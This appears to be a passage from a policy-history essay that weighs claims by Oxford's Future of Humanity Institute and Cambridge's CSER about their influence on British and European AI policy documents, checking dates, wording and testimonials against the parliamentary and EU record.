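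- The All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI recommended looking at AI through "both a national and international lens".

The University of Oxford says that evidence from its Future of Humanity Institute, whose director Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, led the House of Lords to call for more doctoral students, a recommendation that contains no existential-risk language.

As proof, the university cites the parliamentarians' reports. These show that the recommendations exist, but the university names no committee member or clerk who could confirm that FHI prompted them. The university also words its claims carefully. It says that Cotton-Barratt's testimony "informed" the proposal for a commission, and that the Lords made their recommendations "following" evidence from Bostrom and FHI, which describes the order of events.

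The university also credits the commission to Cotton-Barratt's lukewarm answer at the hearing, which is weaker evidence than the joint submission that had proposed such a body. It dates the testimony to 24 March 2016, but the transcript is dated 24 May. It dates both select committees' reports to 2017, but they came out in October 2016 and April 2018. These errors don't disprove the claim, but they suggest that nobody checked it closely against the parliamentary record.

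The recommendation on misuse is more likely to reflect FHI's influence than the one for more PhD places, which almost any university or technology company might have requested. FHI and CSER had helped to write a widely read report on malicious uses of AI, published two months before the Lords' report. According to the University of Cambridge, the Lords cited it in their ninth footnote. That footnote comes near the beginning of a long document, whereas the passages on misuse that Oxford cites are at paragraphs 321 and 329. The citation is therefore good evidence that the committee knew the report, but weaker evidence that it based this recommendation on it.

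The all-party group's wording is closest to FHI's. Its members quoted FHI's Allan Dafoe on AI as both a national and an international issue, and then recommended a national and international lens. But they had met to discuss international perspectives on AI, so they would probably have recommended something similar without Dafoe.

Oxford's list leaves out two better examples, both from 2016. The American research plan for AI called for work on value learning, a topic Bostrom had recommended to the White House that summer, and the main White House report cited his survey of AI researchers. Perhaps nobody at Oxford had compared the texts, or perhaps the university preferred British examples. Either way, the list is a poor guide to which official documents FHI's ideas had reached.

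The university's strongest evidence concerns a donor rather than a government. In October 2020 a programme officer at Open Philanthropy confirmed by email that Bostrom's work had contributed directly to the organisation's decisions. By then Open Philanthropy had committed about $115 million to projects on the risks of advanced AI. It was also FHI's largest funder, so it was not a neutral source, but it was best placed to know why it made its grants. If FHI's ideas affected governments through the experts and fellowships that Open Philanthropy later paid for, a search of FHI's evidence to Parliament would not show that influence.

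### Cambridge's claim about the European White Paper

In its 2021 study, the University of Cambridge made the bolder claim that CSER had "a significant influence" on the European Commission's White Paper on AI, a policy document that prepared the way for the EU's AI Act. The university attributes this influence to two written submissions and to extensive discussions with the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines. The only evidence it lists is a copy of CSER's own advice.

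The university doesn't identify the submissions. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) mention two earlier submissions from their research centres, one on the draft ethics guidelines and one on the White Paper. The university very probably meant these two.

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is dated 19 February 2020, so CSER's reply, dated 15 June, came too late to influence it. *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) mostly defends what the Commission had already proposed, which was rules for high-risk uses of AI, with independent centres testing systems before anyone could use them. Its key recommendation was to keep this framework "and not water it down".

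The wording of the two texts matches closely because CSER was quoting the Commission's earlier text, so the match is not evidence of CSER's influence. Both refer to "significant immaterial damage", "periodic reviews" and an "exceptional instances" clause for uses that are always high-risk.

Avin and Belfield sent their advice on the ethics guidelines to the expert group in early 2019, about a year before the White Paper. They wrote mainly about security and about criminals, terrorists and hostile states misusing AI. The European Commission listed criminal use among the risks of AI in the White Paper's opening paragraph, but a footnote excluded measures against it from the paper's scope. The Commission also excluded military uses.

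CSER's researchers repeated several of the earlier requests in their later reply, which suggests that the Commission had not taken all of the earlier advice.

| Subject | Avin and Belfield, early 2019 | Belfield and colleagues, June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The main theme of the advice | Consider adding security to the White Paper's list of concerns |
| Red teaming (test attacks) | Make extensive use of it | Name it as a defence against attacks |
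| Chips | Build security features into AI hardware | Name hardware security as a defence against attacks |
| Computing resources | Monitoring hardware and other inputs might sometimes be appropriate | Record the computing power used to build and test each system |

The Commission evidently had not adopted these ideas in February, since CSER asked for them in June. The Commission did propose that high-risk systems should withstand attacks and attempts to manipulate their data. Belfield and colleagues welcomed this proposal, which is in the spirit of the 2019 advice. But the ethics guidelines already required technical robustness, so the Commission could have taken the idea from them. At most, CSER's influence through this advice was small and indirect.

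CSER may have had more effect through conversation than through its submissions. Its co-founder Jaan Tallinn sat on the expert group, which gave better access than either submission, though the university doesn't mention his membership when making the claim. The group only advised the Commission, however, and did not write the White Paper. To support the word "significant", the university would have needed a statement from a Commission official or a passage that changed after CSER commented.

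Even if the submissions influenced the White Paper, that would be little evidence of influence on existential-risk language, because neither included a request that the Commission mention extinction or superintelligence. Belfield and colleagues came closest when they listed "advanced systems that are difficult to understand and control" among possible risks, between failures of critical infrastructure and the loss of jobs. They introduced themselves as academic researchers on AI and named the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but not CSER.

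A year later, CSER's researchers did ask for one of the field's own terms. The Commission's draft of the AI Act included a sentence on making high-risk systems robust through backups and fail-safe plans. Clarke and colleagues suggested adding that "measures to ensure specification, assurance and alignment" could also help. This request is much easier to test than the claim about the White Paper because they proposed exact words for a published draft. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with the sentence about backups but without their addition.

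### Better-supported claims, and a lead

Other claims in the same Cambridge study have better evidence. For the Future Generations Bill, the University of Cambridge had a testimonial from the bill's sponsor, Lord Bird. The university also claims that CSER inspired the Finnish government to commission a 2017 report on existential risk and diplomacy, and names a professor of international relations at Tampere University as its source. The professor may be Hiski Haukkala, a former foreign policy adviser to Finland's president, whose visit in November 2019 is recorded in a CSER progress report. If so, the source knew the Finnish government from the inside.

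In FHI's history, Sandberg instead attributes the Finnish report to a workshop that the Global Priorities Project organised with Finland's foreign ministry and that FHI joined. The accounts are compatible because one group can suggest a report and another can write it, and because Haydn Belfield, one of the six authors, joined CSER the month the report came out. But adding up the groups' claims would count this report twice. It would also double-count the report on malicious uses of AI, which both universities list among their achievements.

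The University of Cambridge mentions that the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which CSER's researchers had set up, advised civil servants at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, one of the two departments that ran the Office for AI. This advice may have led to the British strategy's sentence on AGI, but the university gives no date or subject for it, and the civil servants may have worked on something else entirely. The university had no reason to exaggerate the claim, because the strategy did not yet exist when the university made it.

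### Oxford's earlier study of Bostrom

The University of Oxford relied on the number of people and organisations Bostrom had advised in its case study for the previous round of the REF. In 2010 alone, these included a US State Department forum, the insurer Amlin and the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. In 2011, he advised an investment company on talking points for its chief executive's discussion with G8 leaders.

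The university could name only two documents that came out of these roles. They were the Royal Society's report of a 2009 meeting on biomedical risk and a set of proposals from a World Economic Forum council on catastrophic risks. Bostrom was a member of the council, which suggested an international mechanism to identify and prevent such risks. Neither document is a government text, and the university doesn't say which parts, if any, Bostrom wrote.

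The university tried to extend the first example to the US government. It quotes the closing summary from the presidential bioethics commission's session where the report had circulated, omitting text in five places and inserting four words or phrases. The edited quotation is a general remark that the members had heard a lot about values and "the value of understanding risk", and it doesn't mention Bostrom or existential risk.

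The effects the study documents best are on the public, and its only written testimony comes from a BBC education correspondent. An article about Bostrom's work on the BBC's website had 1.2 million readers in one day in April 2013. The insurance company Amlin also put £900,000 into joint research with FHI after taking Bostrom's advice, which is good evidence that he influenced the company, though not that he influenced government.

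### Accounts written for other readers

Groups also describe their influence when no panel is scoring them. In a regular progress report from February 2020, the month of the White Paper, CSER listed talks, workshops and a Whitehall reception under a heading that included the word "impact". It hoped to "reframe the policy debate", but in this part of the report it did not claim to have changed a government text. CSER did write that the all-party group had advised on drafting Lord Bird's bill. A year later, the university credited that advice to CSER's own researchers. Both may have helped, since they worked closely together, but the later account was more favourable to the university.

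Progress reports are more useful than case studies for establishing who met whom. One records that Jason Matheny, then a member of the American national commission on AI, gave a lecture and held a round table at CSER on 1 October 2019. It also records a closed briefing for MPs on biosecurity in January 2020.

Sandberg wrote FHI's history in 2024, after the institute had closed and no longer needed to win grants. He warned that his account would be biased and incomplete. He lists eight staff members whom Parliament had invited to speak, including Cotton-Barratt and Bostrom, but doesn't claim that their appearances led to any recommendation. He is less specific about policy than the university was in 2021.

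He makes larger claims about the influence of ideas. He writes that Toby Ord's *The Precipice* influenced policy in the United Kingdom and at the UN, and that subjects people once sneered at became respectable within a few years. He adds that FHI was often not the only early contributor. These claims are harder to check than a claim about a numbered paragraph, but they fit the official texts better, because several of those texts drew more visibly on the network's published work than on its submissions.

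### Why both sides misjudge influence

Groups also have a reason besides money to overrate their influence. They remember what they sent to a committee and can recognise it in the result, but they seldom read the dozens or hundreds of other submissions. Staff at FHI or CSER could easily have seen a recommendation as their own success when ten other people had also made it.

Officials have reasons to understate the influence of outside groups. A minister who wants a policy to look like the government's own gains nothing by crediting a think tank, and a civil servant might prefer not to explain why a paragraph came from a centre that studies human extinction. Many officials also don't know where their ideas came from. In the 1970s the American sociologist Carol Weiss found that officials seldom acted on a particular study. Research reached them gradually through colleagues, meetings and the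 press, until it seemed like common sense and they could no longer name a source.

The delay makes this worse, because many of the officials will have changed jobs by the end of it. Stevenson and colleagues found that in the 2021 case studies, about ten years passed on average between the start of the research and the end of the effects that universities claimed for it.

Testimonials can instead overstate a group's influence. A politician who has enjoyed working with a research centre has little reason not to write it a warm letter, especially if its funding may depend on one. Even so, Lord Bird's statement that his campaign would not have started without CSER is much better evidence than a copy of CSER's own advice, because he knew why he had acted. The Commission officials who wrote the White Paper could have given similar evidence, but Cambridge listed no statement from any of them.
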